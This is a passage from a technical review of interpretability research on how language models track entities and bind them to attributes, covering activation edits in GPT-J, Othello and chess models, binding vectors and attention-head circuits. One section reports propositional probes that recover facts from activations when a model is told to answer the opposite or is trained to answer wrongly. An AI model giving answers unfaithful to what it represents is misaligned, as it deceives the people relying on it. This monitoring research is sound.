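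The first test of REMEDI used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J read one sentence from a biography, which identified the person only by first name, and ranked 28 possible occupations for that person. It ranked the correct occupation first 55% of the time. After REMEDI wrote the content of the same sentence into the activation at the person's name, accuracy rose to 71%. The edit added no information that wasn't in the prompt, so some of the original errors came from failing to apply the sentence to the person. When the prompt contained no biography, the edit raised accuracy from 5% to 66%.

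REMEDI could also override what GPT-J had learned about well-known entities. Hernandez and colleagues tested this with false facts, such as that a famous footballer plays tennis. When the prompt stated the false fact, GPT-J gave it a higher probability than the true one 80.2% of the time. When REMEDI wrote the false fact into the entity's activation, the rate rose to 98.2%, and the model's answers about similar entities did not change.

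The edits often changed more about the entity than the intended fact. After REMEDI edited GPT-J's representation of the mathematician Leonhard Euler to encode that he worked in opera, the model described him as a composer born in Venice. On a measure of similarity between the model's descriptions of an entity before and after the edit, REMEDI scored 24.8, compared with 40.5 for stating the fact in the prompt. Some of these extra changes may be reasonable inferences, since opera is more closely associated with Italy than with Switzerland, but they make it hard to say that the edit changed only one attribute.

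REMEDI shows that a change at a single token and layer can be enough to make a model treat an entity differently. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally represents attributes, because training rewarded any change that produced the desired words. To test whether REMEDI's directions match those normal representations, Hernandez and colleagues used them to read unedited activations. They predicted that GPT-J would ignore a new fact in the prompt if the entity's activation was more closely aligned with the old fact. These predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the model's behaviour, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary probe for true facts (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). REMEDI's directions therefore overlap only to a limited extent with the information that GPT-J uses.

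The experiments also involve attributes that don't change in the text, such as an occupation or a sport, so they don't test whether a model updates an entity's state after an event and then uses the updated state.

### Flipping discs in Othello

Board games allow a stricter test because changing one square changes which moves are legal elsewhere on the board, and the rules determine exactly which ones. A probe trained only to identify what is on each square has no information about those moves. If an edit based on the probe leads the model to produce the correct new moves, the model itself must have computed how the edit changes what is legal.

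In Othello, players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model has 25 million parameters, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Its training data contained only lists of squares such as "E6", without the board or the rules.

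Othello-GPT's top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It could not have achieved this by memorising games, because the error rate was still 0.02% when Li, Hopkins and colleagues left out of its training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

Their linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, but a probe with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. To flip a disc, they changed the activation until this nonlinear probe read the opposite colour:

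`h_new = h − α ∂L/∂h`

*L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the edited board, and *α* sets the size of each step. The derivative gives the direction in which *L* rises fastest, so a step in the opposite direction moves the reading towards the new colour. The edits changed the last token's activation from the fourth layer onwards. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers could restore the original colour using information from earlier tokens.

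To score the edit, they counted the legal moves on the edited board and compared them with the same number of the model's top predictions. The error is the number of illegal moves included plus the number of legal moves missed. The average error was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one and therefore counts twice, so an error of 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

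When the test was repeated on 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in Othello-GPT's training data led to such a board, so the model could not have memorized the right moves.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler version of the edit. Earlier linear probes classified each square as black, white or empty, with about 75% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues instead labelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, which raised accuracy to 99.6%. To flip a disc to "mine", they added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer.

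This gave an average error of 0.10, about the same as the nonlinear method. Removing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced the error from 2.73 to 0.02. Because these edits used a fixed direction for each square and state, their success makes it less likely that the earlier result depended on searching for a special change to each activation.

Othello-GPT may still have other ways to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, few squares are empty, so a simpler rule might pick out the legal ones. But when they edited the model's represented board in 1,000 late positions, the average error was only 0.112. The model therefore responded to the represented board even at a stage when it might not always need it.

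### Removing pieces in chess

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two models on 16 million online chess games between people, written as ordinary lists of moves. The models had 25 million and 50 million parameters. Linear probes classified over 99% of squares correctly in both models, compared with about 75% in untrained models.

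Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations. The list of moves in the prompt stayed the same. He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal on the board with the piece and on the board without it.

| Model | Edit | Legal with the piece on the board (%) | Legal with the piece removed (%) |
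|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | None | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers | Piece removed | 81.8 | 90.4 |
| 16 layers | None | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers | Piece removed | 85.4 | 92.0 |

This measure is less demanding than the one for Othello, which required the whole set of legal moves. An edit that only stopped the model from moving the chosen piece would improve the score, because most of the unedited model's illegal moves used that piece. But the edited models also made moves that were possible only if the piece was gone, such as moving a queen onto the piece's square. The smaller model's moves were legal without the piece 8.6 percentage points more often than with it, so at least 8.6% of them were legal only without it.

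When Karvonen removed the pawn on c2 from the model's representation, the other pawns also became less distinct in the probes' outputs. Success varied widely by layer. In the smaller model, editing only the first layer succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the fifth and 42.5% for the last.

*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) reports a larger test, with nearly 500,000 edits to a 12-layer chess model. After an edit to remove a piece, the model put 88.8% of its probability on moves that were legal on the new board, compared with 41.0% without the edit. The size of the edit does not explain this effect, because edits along the probe's direction left the model's top choice unchanged only 0.05% of the time, compared with 98.75% for a random vector of the same length.

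Another intervention in the study added the whole activation from six tokens later in the same game. Only 62.0% of the probability then fell on moves that were legal in the later position, even though the added vector came from a real game. Adding the later activation leaves the original one in place and mixes two boards, so this is not a clean test of replacing the whole vector. But it shows that adding a vector that contains the right board can be a poor way to write that board into the representation.

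Probe accuracy did not reliably predict where edits would work. Probes decoded the board state best at layers 7 and 8, while edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. One explanation in the study is that the model has already used the board state by the later layers, so changing it there comes too late.

The same study also gives an example of moving a piece instead of only removing one. After White moved a pawn to e4 and Black moved one to d5, the model put 75.8% of its probability on White capturing the pawn. The edit moved Black's pawn to e5 in the represented board, where it blocked White's pawn. The model then put 76% on moving White's d2 pawn and almost none on moving the blocked pawn.

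### From board games to ordinary text

Othello-GPT and the chess models show that a model trained on text-like sequences can learn to represent a state and use it. They are weaker evidence that a general language model does the same with boxes or characters in a story. Legal moves depend on the board at every step, so representing the board accurately helps a model trained only on games with every prediction. A general model can often rely on common knowledge instead, so it may track the exact state only when simpler cues fail, or not at all.

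Games also have a fixed set of squares and pieces. A probe can learn a direction for "my pawn on c2" because that combination means the same thing in every game. In ordinary text, a new character may appear with any name, object and location, and the model has to connect them as it reads. An editing method that relies on one fixed direction for each fact may not work on such text.

Scale and training data also matter. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn that small models built for this kind of research may differ from large language models in design, training objective, data and size. Among game models, Karvonen reports that the linear edits worked poorly on a version of Othello-GPT trained on human games. He suspected that it had been trained on too few games. The edits worked much better on his chess models, which were trained on about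 120 times as many human games. This result supports his explanation but doesn't confirm it, because he also switched from Othello to chess.

Few studies make comparable edits with recipes or stories. *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation* (2025) describes tests in which a model reads a procedure and writes out the state of each entity. Liu's bAbI experiment decodes the locations of people and objects. Neither shows what happens when the represented state changes but the text stays the same.

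Dai and Fan tested this with short histories of objects swapping places. While Gemma-4-26b, an open model, was processing one history, they transplanted the state from another into it. This could make the model answer with the other history's locations. But when the model reasoned in writing before answering, it appeared to work out the locations again from the text. In 38 of the 39 complete replies after an edit, it placed the changed object where the text put it. Whether a state edit lasts therefore depends partly on whether the model can rebuild the original state from its context.

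Sometimes an edit works no better than a random one. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout of an agent's activations predicted how strongly it favoured particular actions, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Yet steering at the same place produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, the same as a random vector. According to the paper, this does not make the representation irrelevant to the agent's choices, since the edits covered only some layers and directions. There was also no steering direction known to work in this model, so there was no way to check whether the method could change the action.

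## Swapping the vectors that bind entities to attributes

A text can pair any name with any object, so a model needs some way to record new pairings as it reads, which is called the binding problem. If a text describes a green square and a blue circle, a model that stored only the words "green", "square", "blue" and "circle" would have the same information as if the square were blue and the circle green. To identify the square's colour, it also has to store which colour goes with which shape.

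Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve it with tags. On this hypothesis, the activation of an entity is the sum of two parts, and so is the activation of its attribute:

`h_entity = f_E(entity) + b_E(k)`

`h_attribute = f_A(attribute) + b_A(k)`

The *f* parts represent the content, such as "square" or "green". The *b* parts are binding vectors, which depend only on the tag *k*, not on the words. The first pair in the text gets tag 1 and the second gets tag 2. The vectors *b_E(1)* and *b_A(1)* don't have to be equal, as long as the model can match them. To answer a question about the square, the model looks for the colour with the same tag as the square.

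Most of the experiments used the open model LLaMA-30B and texts of two short sentences. In one example, the first sentence places Alice in the capital of France and the second places Bob in the capital of Thailand. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model should answer "Bangkok". Feng and Steinhardt edited a token's activations at all layers together. They kept the activations of the other tokens in the text fixed, so an edit to "France" could not change the activations for the sentence about Bob.

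### Moving activations to other texts and positions

According to the hypothesis, the activation at "France" contains the country and tag 1, but nothing about Alice. Feng and Steinhardt tested this by replacing that activation with the activation of the first country in another text. If the other text was about Carol in Italy, the model should place Alice in Rome, because "Italy" also has tag 1. The model favoured the new country's capital for Alice, and its answer for Bob stayed the same. If the activation at "Italy" had contained Carol's name instead of a tag, nothing would have linked it to Alice.

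Feng and Steinhardt replaced both the name and the country in the first pair, and the model then answered correctly for the new name. When it was asked about Alice, who was no longer in the edited activations, its outputs did not clearly favor any answer.

Another possible explanation for these results is that the model matches names with countries by position, since "France" and "Italy" have the same position in their texts. LLaMA doesn't add a token's position to the residual stream but applies it at each layer when it compares tokens, so Feng and Steinhardt could change a token's apparent position without changing its activation. They gradually moved the two names until they had traded places, and then did the same with the countries.

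The answers did not switch, as they would have if position determined the pairing. Moving the names had almost no effect. Moving the countries slightly raised the probability of whichever country came later, whoever the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a general bias towards later tokens and correct for it when they measure accuracy.

The test rules out the token's position at the time of answering as the main basis for the pairing. The tag could still record the order in which the pairs appeared. The model would have stored that order in the activations while reading, so changing a token's apparent position afterwards would not alter it.

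### Exchanging the binding vectors

A more direct test exchanges the binding vectors and leaves the content alone. Feng and Steinhardt could not observe the vectors themselves, but they could estimate the difference between them:

`Δ_E = average activation of second entities − average activation of first entities`

Averaging across 500 texts with different names should cancel the content parts and leave *b_E(2) − b_E(1)*. Adding *Δ_E* to the first entity and subtracting it from the second then swaps their tags. The attributes have their own difference, *Δ_A*, which works the same way.

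The table shows what should happen with the text "The square is green. The circle is blue."

| Exchange tags on | Square | Green | Circle | Blue | Predicted colour of the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Green |
| Shapes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Blue |
| Colours | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Blue |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Green |

The last row is decisive because it shows that the edits don't merely damage the model. Damage could also produce wrong answers, but a second damaging edit would not restore the right ones.

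Feng and Steinhardt ran this experiment on the texts about people and countries. The next table shows how often the model preferred the original answer to the other person's, in percent. The last two columns show the results for random vectors of the same length.

| Exchange tags on | First person | Second person | First person, random | Second person, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99 | 100 | – | – |
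| Countries | 0 | 3 | 98 | 100 |
| Names | 0 | 1 | 98 | 100 |
| Both | 97 | 99 | 97 | 100 |

The measure compares only the two answers that the text supports, so a model choosing between them at random would score about 50%. Scores near 0% therefore mean that the model gave the other person's city, as the hypothesis predicts.

The model also used the edited pairing in further reasoning. In a harder task, the question added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan", and LLaMA-65B had to say which colour Elizabeth likes, given that she lives in the capital of France. Without any exchange of tags, it gave the original answer 73% of the time for the first person and 79% for the second. Exchanging the tags on only the names or only the countries reduced this to between 24% and 28%, and exchanging both restored it to 71% and 77%.

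### Other texts and an exception

Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether binding vectors from one kind of text work in another. In texts with three people and three countries, they first removed the differences between the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%). They then added differences that they had estimated from other texts:

| Source of the binding vectors | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
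| The same kind of text | 88 |
| "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" | 87 |
| Foods that people like | 80 |
| Coloured shapes | 71 |
| Short biographies | 47 |
| Random vectors | 31 |

The "respectively" sentences list both names before either country, so the vectors can't simply mark adjacent words. The method worked least well on the biographies, perhaps because it edits single tokens and each attribute is about a sentence long. Feng and Steinhardt found binding vectors in every sufficiently large model they tried from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the swaps worked more reliably in larger models.

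Multiple-choice questions were an exception. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, a film review to classify and a list of labels. One list read "C: Negative, A: Positive" and another "A: Negative, C: Positive". They copied the activations at the end of each option, for example at "ative" and the space after it, from one list to the other. This almost completely reversed which letter the model gave for which option. On the binding-vector hypothesis, it should have had no effect, because both lists give the same options in the same order.

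In this task, the option's activation already contained the letter, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. REMEDI similarly writes an occupation into the activation at a person's name. A model can therefore store pairings in more than one way, so a binding-vector swap could fail on some texts even though the model uses the pairing.

### Binding by order of mention

In these texts the first pair always has tag 1, so Feng and Steinhardt's swaps cannot distinguish an arbitrary tag from a record of order. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for the order itself. Their texts list seven objects, each in its own box. One text puts the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H, then the coat, string, watch and meat, in that order, in four more boxes, and ends with "Box Z contains the".

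Dai and colleagues collected Llama2-7B's activations at the box's letter in the final, unfinished sentence and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. In middle layers such as the eighth, the boxes' activations lined up along one direction in the order the boxes were mentioned. They call this signal the ordering ID, and the few directions that contain it a low-rank subspace.

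Dai and colleagues tested whether the model uses this direction by moving the activation at "Z" along it in equal steps. Without the edit, the model answered "coffee". After one to six steps, it answered "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat". The answer moved down the list, but "map" came up twice and "coat" never did. They explain that each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, so a fixed step can stay within one range or jump over the next. Across six sets of texts, such as ones in which people sell or push objects, each object's logit was highest at roughly the number of steps that matched its place in the list.

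They got a similar pattern when they took the size of the step from the activations themselves:

`h_new = h + αBᵀs_k`

*B* projects an activation onto the subspace, and *s_k* is the average difference between the activations for the box in place *k* and the first box, measured within the subspace. This edit is similar to Feng and Steinhardt's but changes only the directions that contain the order. Dai and colleagues report the same tendency in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

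The signal encodes the order of the boxes rather than their token positions. Adding filler such as "I will find out that" before the list moves all the boxes to later positions without changing their order. The value along the direction correlated strongly with the order and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

The signal also hardly depends on whether the text says the object is in the box. Dai and colleagues replaced "The apple is in Box E" with sentences such as "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E", and the ordering values of the apple and Box E still matched almost as closely as before.

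An ordering ID is still abstract in one way, since "second" can apply to any pair of words. But an activation that carries "second pair" doesn't represent the fact that Box 1 contains the watch. The same activation in another text would lead the model to whatever that text mentions second. A successful swap therefore shows that the model uses the activation to select a pair, while the contents of the pair come from elsewhere in the text.

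It also suggests where the mechanism should have difficulty. Order is enough to identify the right object when each box appears once with one object, but not when a text puts three objects in the same box or moves an object later. And if order is a scale instead of a set of separate labels, a model should confuse neighbouring pairs more often than distant ones. An experiment by Feng and Steinhardt fits this prediction. When they gave two pairs binding vectors of their own choosing, LLaMA-13B answered at close to chance if the vectors were similar but accurately if they were far apart.

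Dai and colleagues analysed activations only in the final, unfinished sentence, not in the list, so they did not directly observe how the ordering ID relates to the binding vectors that the model creates while processing the list. The claim that the two largely coincide is based on their similar effects on the answer.

### Reading out whole propositions

If matching binding vectors mark which words belong together, researchers can use them to decode complete facts. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) did this with Tulu-2-13B. From the activations for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", a propositional probe should produce WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

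The probe works in three steps:

1. Ordinary linear probes check each token for a name, a country, an occupation or a food.
2. For each country, occupation or food, the method measures how well its binding vector matches that of each name.
3. It assigns the attribute to the name with the best match.

This method needs only one probe for each category and a measure of how well two binding vectors match. Training probes for whole facts would take one for every combination of name and attribute.

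To find that measure, Feng and colleagues started with a text about two people and moved the binding vectors of both pairs to their midpoint. The model could then no longer tell which attribute belonged to whom, so it gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5. Next, they shifted the activations of the names by a vector *x* and those of the attributes by a vector *y*. If *x* and *y* match as binding vectors, the probability of the right answer, *F(x, y)*, should rise above 0.5. The second derivative of *F* with respect to *x* and *y* gives a matrix that shows which directions match which:

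`H = ∇x ∇y F(x, y)`

The 50 strongest of this matrix's 5,120 directions were enough to swap the pairings. They also worked in texts with three people, although Feng and colleagues had computed them from texts with two. Distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace from examples, found directions that could swap the pairings of the first two people but not those of the second and third.

The measure of matching was less reliable than the swaps. With three people, it did not clearly separate the second person from the third, even though swapping their binding vectors in the same subspace worked. Feng and colleagues conclude that the method may be too noisy for texts with more than two entities. They also found that the subspace partly captures the words' relative order, which supports the link between binding vectors and ordering IDs.

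They trained the probes on simple template sentences about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a food, and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations of the stories. They also tried to make the model's answers unfaithful to the text, by adding the instruction "Always answer the opposite" or by training the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The table compares the propositions from the probes with those from asking the model questions. The score is the number of propositions shared with the correct list divided by the number that appear in either list.

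| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, "answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, "answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, "answer the opposite" | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish, trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The instruction halved the model's answer score on templates and stories but did not change the probes' score. After the training on wrong answers, the probes still recovered many of the facts but got all six right for only 9% of the texts. The model answered questions about people's genders less accurately when their occupations went against the stereotype, and the probes showed the same gender bias to a smaller extent. Feng and colleagues take this to mean that the bias affects how the model binds gender to occupation as well as how it answers.

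Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a text faithfully even when their answers about it are false. The swaps support the claim that the model uses the binding subspace when it answers normally. In the tests with false answers, however, they decoded the propositions but did not change them, so the results don't show whether the false answers depend on the decoded propositions.

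The probes also assign every attribute to some name. Given "Greg has never lived in Peru", they could well output that Greg lives in Peru, because the method does not represent negation. Dai and colleagues' result for unrelated objects and boxes suggests the same risk, since two words can match in order even when the text does not relate them.

### Several relations for one entity

One number per pair isn't enough when a text states several facts of the same kind about a person. If Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin, both cities belong to Jose, and the model has to keep the birthplace apart from the home. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, proposed that models use two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation. Each combination is a cell in a grid:

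| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

A linear method predicted both indices from the activations at the attribute words, such as "Berlin". In the middle layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct, two to five directions were enough for good predictions. In a plot of the two main directions, the activations formed a rough grid, with entities along one direction and relations along the other.

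To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues moved the activation of an attribute to many points across it. Their prompts gave an example, as in "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", so that the model had to work out the relation instead of just matching the text's wording. "Berlin" had its highest logit when its activation was in the cell for Jose's home, and the logit fell smoothly as the activation moved away. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions greatly reduced accuracy, while random directions had little or no effect. Qwen3-8B behaved similarly.

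They could also change which relation the model looked up. In one text, a table was manufactured in Australia and designed in Italy, while a brush was manufactured in China and designed in France. The correct completion of the prompt "given like table to Australia, brush to" is "China", where the brush was manufactured. Shifting the relation index at "Australia" from "manufactured" to "designed" moved the answer towards "France". In all five kinds of text, similar shifts lowered the logit of the original answer and raised the logit of the answer expected after the shift.

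The relation index reflects more than the order in which relations appear. In a shorter version of the paper, Dai and colleagues changed the order in which a text gives a person's birthplace, home and favourite city. The directions still predicted the original indices well, with an R² of about 0.8 (1 is perfect). Attributes were also closer together in the subspace when their relations had similar meanings. The directions carried over less well between subjects such as cities and jobs, where R² was mostly between 0.45 and 0.8. They may therefore be partly specific to each kind of text.

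### Words and roles in one activation

So far, each word's activation carries its own tag. But the activation at a full stop can contain information about a whole sentence, including who did what to whom. Simply adding vectors for "linguist", "student", "subject" and "object" would lose this, because the sum is the same whichever of them is the subject. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that models represent something close to a sum of products:

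`h = W(f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + …) + b`

Each filler *f* is a vector for a word, and each role *r* is a vector for a word's place in the sentence. The operation ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, giving a grid of numbers. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the grid for "the linguist will see the student" has the vector for "linguist" in its first column and the vector for "student" in its second. *W* and *b* then convert the grid into an activation.

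This formula predicts what activation patching does. Replacing "actor" with "linguist" as the subject should change the activation by

`W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject)`

Zhang and McCoy tested this with pairs of prompts such as "the actor will see the student" and "the linguist will see the student", each followed by "the student will be seen by the". They first patched recorded activations between the two runs. They then repeated the experiment with activations constructed by adding the predicted difference to an activation from the other prompt. They did this at every layer and token in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The effects of the recorded and constructed activations correlated above 0.999 in all three models.

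The result shows that the formula captures the part of the activation that matters for this edit, but it is weaker evidence for the multiplication itself. Only the subject changes in these pairs, so a model with a separate, unrelated vector for each combination of word and role would allow the same edit. The formula has the advantage of using the same vector for "linguist" as subject and as object. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang and McCoy found that it could also approximate activations for combinations they had left out when fitting it. All the sentences had the same subject-verb-object form, and they specified the roles in advance.

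### How binding vectors emerge in training

Binding-vector swaps can also measure whether a model has acquired the mechanism. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on sequences structured like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall". The actual sequences used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so a model could not learn the answers from the tokens alone.

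Li and Webb edited the activation at the last token, which names the entity being asked about. They subtracted the average activation for questions about one pair and added the average for questions about the other. They estimated these averages from half of the entities and tested the edit on the rest. The flip rate is the share of tests in which the model then gave the other pair's attribute. It was 100% both for a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, and for a simpler network without attention heads.

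The training data affected the flip rate more than the type of network did. When any token could be an entity or an attribute, the flip rate was 100%. It fell to 44% when each token always had the same role in training. With a vocabulary of five tokens it was 23%, while larger vocabularies gave rates at or near 100%. Networks trained on varied data may learn a general way of matching pairs because the data leaves fewer shortcuts based on particular tokens.

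Li and Webb's patching experiment suggests that the tags record order, although they describe the tags as symbol-like. They ran the transformer on two sequences with the same pairings in the opposite order, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice". The right answer to both is "friendly". Patching certain attention heads from the first run into the second shifted the answer towards "tall", the attribute in the second sequence's first pair, so the patch carried over Alice's place in the list rather than her attribute.

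## How a stored binding is looked up to give an answer

Binding vectors and ordering IDs mark which words in a text belong together, but they affect the answer only if a later step reads them. In a transformer, attention heads do this reading, because no other component moves information between tokens. At each token, a head computes a query from the residual stream and compares it with a key computed at that token and at every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from the token with that key:

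`weight of token s at token t ∝ exp(q_t · k_s / √d)`

Here *q_t* is the query, *k_s* is the key, and *d* is the number of entries in each. The head copies a third vector computed at token *s*, called the value. Queries and keys determine where a head reads, and values determine what it copies. An experiment can change the queries or keys without changing the values, or the reverse.

### The heads that find the object

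In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) identified the attention heads Llama-7B uses to answer questions about boxes. Each text lists seven boxes, each holding one object that never moves. A shortened version puts the document in Box X, the pot in Box Y and the cross in Box Z, and ends with "Box X contains the". The list names each object before its box, so the model can't answer by finding an earlier copy of the final phrase and repeating the word after it.

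They used path patching, a narrower form of activation patching. If researchers replace a head's output in the ordinary way, the change reaches every later component, and the effect could come through any of them. Path patching changes the output of one head, the sender, only as it arrives at one other component, the receiver. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the original text and record the probability of the right object, *p_orig*.
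2. Run it on a second text with random boxes, objects and question, and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original text again, but give the receiver the sender's output from the second run. Record the new probability, *p_patch*.
4. Compute the score `(p_patch − p_orig) / p_orig`.

A score of −0.5 means that changing this one path halved the probability of the right object. Prakash and colleagues began with the model's output as the receiver and kept the heads with the most negative scores. They then treated those heads as receivers, looked for the heads that fed them, and repeated this step back through the model. They also checked whether each sender affected a receiver's query, which influences where the receiver reads, or its value, which influences what the receiver copies.

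After they dropped the heads that added less than 1% to performance, 72 remained, in four groups. The table lists the groups in the order information passes through them.

| Group | Token where it acts | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | The box's label in the list | 5 | Collect information from the clause about that box |
| Position detectors | The box's label in the question | 20 | Use this information to work out the object's position in the list |
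| Position transmitters | The last token | 7 | Bring the position to the last token |
| Value fetchers | The last token | 40 | Use the position in their queries, read from the object and copy it |

The model copies the object's identity directly from the object's token to the last token. Only the object's position passes through the label of its box first.

To check these roles, Prakash and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from source prompts that had other boxes and objects. In one test, the source prompt asked about its third box, which held a computer. Heads that carry the position should make the model answer "cross", the third object in the original text, while heads that carry the object should make it answer "computer". An optimiser selected the heads that best fitted each description. All 40 value fetchers carried the object, and 5 of the 7 transmitters and 14 of the 20 detectors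 carried the position. The structure readers fitted neither description, nor a third in which heads carry the box's label, so their role in the table is based only on where they read from.

These 72 heads were enough for the task. When Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average, Llama-7B still answered 66% of questions correctly, the same as the full model, whereas random sets of 72 heads scored about 0%. But other heads can partly compensate when some of the 72 are removed. Without the position transmitters, accuracy fell to 2% in the 72-head version and to 23% in the full model. Guessing among the seven objects would score 14%. Prakash and colleagues suggest that their search missed some heads, or that backup heads become active only when the usual ones are missing.

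Path patching has since found similar groups of heads in newer models. Tang and colleagues identified the same four groups in CodeLlama-13B. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studied Gemma and Llama models on texts in which two boxes swap contents. The full Gemma2-9B model answered every question correctly. With only 38 of its 672 heads it still got 89% right, whereas random sets of 38 heads got 34%.

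Oh and Demberg also separated where the heads read from what they copy. They patched only the attention pattern, the weights that set how much a head reads from each token. In the base text, the answer was the sock, the second object in the list. When the pattern came from a run in which the answer was the first object, patching one group of heads raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the base text, by 6.79. When the source text had different objects in the same places, patching the pattern raised the logit of the source's object by only 0.26. These heads therefore select a place in the text and copy whichever object is there.

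### Transplanting activations from a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised Llama-7B's accuracy on questions about boxes from 66% to 82% in two versions, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B. Prakash and colleagues asked whether the fine-tuned models had learned a new method or become better at the old one.

With only the 72 heads found in Llama-7B, Goat-7B scored 73% and FLoat-7B 72%, so both rely largely on the same heads. Prakash and colleagues then used path patching on the fine-tuned models and found sets of 175 heads, in the same four groups at the same tokens. When they kept only Goat-7B's 175 heads in the original Llama-7B, its accuracy rose from 66% to 77%, so some of its other heads seem to lower its accuracy.

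To find which step had improved, they ran a fine-tuned model and Llama-7B on the same text and copied the outputs of one group of heads from the first into the second. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, and copying the position transmitters' outputs also raised it substantially. This suggests that the models encode the information in much the same way, since Llama-7B's later layers could use activations from a model with different weights.

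The value fetchers act last, so their outputs already include any improvement in the earlier steps, and the transplant would have worked even if the value fetchers themselves had not changed. The position transmitters pass on the object's position before the model fetches the object, so the gain from these heads shows that at least some of the improvement comes from better information about that position.

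### Looking up what a character believes

Language models can use a similar lookup, with more steps, to answer questions about what a character in a story believes. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied this mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. When the question is what Bob believes a container holds, the answer is "beer" for the bottle but "unknown" for the cup, because the prompt says that characters form beliefs only from actions they perform or observe.

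The beliefs here are those of characters in the story, not the model's own. In the simplest stories, where neither character sees the other, the model doesn't need to represent a belief that differs from the facts. It only has to check whether a character, a container and a drink belong together, so the task resembles the binding tasks but has one more item in each group.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a mechanism they call a lookback. The model copies one piece of information, such as a character's ordering ID, to two places. One copy, the address, is at an earlier token, alongside content that may be needed later, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, is at a later token. An attention head computes its query from the pointer and its key from the address. The query and key match because they come from the same information, so the head copies the payload to the later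 token. This would let a model store a story before seeing the question, without preparing an answer to every possible question.

Answering the question about Bob takes two lookbacks:

1. The token "beer" holds the ordering IDs of Bob and the bottle as an address, with the ordering ID of the drink as the payload. The question supplies the IDs of Bob and the bottle as a pointer at the last token. The match fetches "first drink", but not yet the word "beer".
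2. "First drink" then serves as a pointer itself. It matches the same ID at the token "beer", and the model fetches the word.

To test each part separately, Prakash and colleagues patched different tokens in 80 pairs of stories that the model had answered correctly. In the table, the right answer for the base story is "coffee", the second drink. The source stories reverse the order of the characters and containers and, in every row except the third, also use new drinks.

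| What the patch should replace | Tokens patched | Predicted answer | Layers where this worked |
|---|---|---|---|
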